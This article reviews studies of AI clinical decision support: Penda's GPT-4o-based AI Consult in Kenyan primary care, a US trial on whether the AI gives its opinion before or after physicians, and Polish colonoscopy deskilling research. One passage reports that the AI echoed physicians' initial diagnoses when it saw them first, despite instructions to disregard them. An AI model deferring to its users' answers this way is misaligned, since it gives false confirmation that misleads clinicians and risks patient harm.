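Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works in an earlier study at Penda:

1. The officer fills in a part of the record, such as the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the officer moves on to another part, the software sends GPT-4o everything in the record so far, along with Kenyan guidelines.
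3. About three seconds later, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.
4. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. After a change, the software checks the record again.

Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final version gives feedback after the officer records a decision but, ideally, before the patient hears it.

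An officer who has already written a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's. This protection is incomplete because a comment on the patient's history can hint at a diagnosis before the officer has chosen one. The software also stores what the officer wrote before and after each alert. Researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR from ordinary visits, without a separate test, if experts judged both entries and the alert, but neither study did this.

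One officer, Njeri, says that without AI Consult she would have missed an abnormal sound in an infant's heart, according to WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The tool had not examined the child, but it prompted a clinician to check again.

### Fewer errors after coaching

Korom and colleagues' study ran from January to April 2025 at 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. 108 physicians who did not know about the tool then looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits.

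Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Patients did not clearly benefit. Among the roughly 39% of patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

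The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, and they judged only the written record. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made the same care look better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The later trial had funding from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in that trial's design or analysis.

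Penda tracked how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called "left in red". For officers without AI Consult, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, so showing officers the alerts made little difference to what they did.

Penda then made the tool faster and began coaching. Colleagues who used the tool well gave officers weekly feedback, and managers told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Coaching probably helped, but the improvements to the software could explain some of the change.

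Officers in the randomised trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, seem to have often disregarded good alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. Even if the advice was good in all 195, they fully followed only 21% of the good advice. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons, such as a drug being out of stock, but under-reliance on this scale could help explain why patients did not clearly benefit.

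Ignoring an alert can be dangerous. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw the alerts, because the pop-ups were not yet reliable.

Still, a low left-in-red rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement, because rightly overriding a bad alert raises the rate as much as ignoring a good one. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections in red even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The experts in the trial judged 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. By the end of the earlier study, the officers with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have corrected every mistake or cleared alerts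 by adding an explanation, but some may also have followed bad advice to make the alert go away.

### Why a good alert can be wrong most of the time

Every alert takes some of the clinician's attention away from the patient. If too many are false, clinicians start to dismiss them without reading, which is called alert fatigue. Penda found that officers could begin ignoring alerts when it set the alert threshold too low. At one stage of testing, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert about notes the officer was still writing.

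The share of alerts that are true depends on how common errors are, as well as on how good the software is. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. If *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong, then:

$$\text{share of alerts that are true} = \frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.1(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 decisions in three invented clinics.

| Decisions that are wrong | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
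|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The software is equally good in all three clinics. In the first, a clinician learns that an alert usually means a mistake. In the third, a clinician who dismisses every alert will be right 93% of the time but will miss eight errors that the software caught. A tool that works well in a clinic with many errors could therefore be a nuisance in one with few. If clinicians learn from the tool and make fewer errors, its alerts will become less credible unless the developer raises the alert threshold, which would reduce false alerts but let more errors through.

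Korom and colleagues published how often physicians found an error in visits that ended with each colour:

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Officers had already resolved some alerts by the end of the visit, so these figures are not the shares of all red alerts that were correct. They do show that errors in diagnosis and treatment were much more common after red than after green. The colour was almost uninformative about errors in the choice of tests, so officers had good reason to distrust it there.

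Officers may trust the green tick too much. It means that the model found no problems, and Penda added it because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Yet the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green tick. An officer who assumes the tick means the treatment is right will often be wrong, and nothing on the screen will prompt them to check again.

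### Whether the AI should speak first

AI Consult comments after the clinician has decided, but an assistant could also give its opinion first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the chat, and then saw the AI's analysis. In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing the two opinions and criticising each diagnosis.

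Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without it. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a statistically significant difference.

This result does not mean that physicians judge advice better when they see it first, because the AI alone averaged 87% and following it more closely would tend to raise their scores however well they judged it. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and physicians who saw the AI's analysis first never recorded an answer of their own, so nobody can calculate how often they gave up a correct one. When physicians answered first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

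Letting the physician go first had an unexpected drawback, because the physician's answers seemed to influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it saw the physician's answers first, even though its instructions were to disregard them. A physician might take such agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the physician's own answers.

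AI Consult also reads the clinician's diagnosis before commenting on it, which may incline it to agree. Its instructions to look for problems may reduce this tendency, but neither Kenyan study tested this. A developer could keep the two opinions independent by having the AI analyse the patient's symptoms and test results before it sees the clinician's diagnosis, and hiding that analysis until the clinician has answered. This might still not preserve the clinician's judgement, since the specialists who used PULSE moved closer to its answers after giving their own.

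### Signs that clinicians learned

Someone who uses an assistant for months may learn from its corrections or stop practising the skills needed to correct it. Korom and colleagues found signs of learning. Over the study, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record came back red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, but stayed at 45–50% among those without it. Officers with the tool were apparently avoiding some mistakes before it could point them out.

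The comparison group makes this fairly good evidence that something changed, but it is less clear what. Officers may have learned to write notes that GPT-4o would not flag, such as by always recording vital signs. That can be useful, since a serious illness can go unnoticed without them, but it doesn't show that the officers became better at diagnosis. They may also have learned as much from their coaches as from the alerts. The officers with the highest left-in-red rates improved at first but then slipped back, so the tool did not engage everyone.

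The study also never took the tool away from officers who had been using it, so it cannot show how they would do without it or whether they had become better at recognising a wrong alert. An officer could make fewer mistakes with the tool and still become less willing to question its alerts.

Any lasting learning may have affected the randomised trial too. Its enrolment began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some officers in the trial's control group may already have spent weeks using AI Consult, which would have made the two groups more alike.

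### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

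When working without AI, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. Endoscopists who expect the software to mark adenomas may search less actively, and may keep doing so when it is off.

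Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out to Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. But their total workload may not have risen much, because the study counted only patients with symptoms or other reasons for an examination. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more of these patients.

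The suspension raises a more serious problem because the new patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases. The results with AI also suggest that the patients changed. In the three months after its introduction, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had achieved without it, although randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. The endoscopists could have lost more skill than AI could make up for, the patients could have had fewer adenomas, or the difference could be due to chance.

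The harm to patients is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest drops, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, Osmani suggested that the endoscopists might have changed their habits instead. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call such a change "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot adenomas might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues do not consider this harmful in itself, provided that hospitals schedule practice with the AI off and measure performance with and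 without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

A longer study, which followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, found no such decline, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low starting rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But the study was not randomised, and those who improved might have improved even more without AI.

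The Kenyan and Polish results may differ partly because people used the tools differently. With AI Consult, officers still had to reach a decision before the software commented on it, so they practised making decisions in every visit. The colonoscopy software marks adenomas while the endoscopist is still searching, so when it is on, the endoscopist may rarely have to find one unaided. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their tasks, their participants' experience and what they measured.

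Penda could easily test for both learning and lost skill, because AI Consult can already run without showing its alerts. Switching experienced users to this silent mode for randomly chosen weeks would show how many mistakes they make without help. In other weeks, experts could review the alerts that officers receive and track whether the officers become more or less likely to reject the bad ones. Although Korom told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this", a few weeks without the tool would probably be an acceptable risk, because the trial found no significant rise in treatment failure among patients whose officers lacked it.
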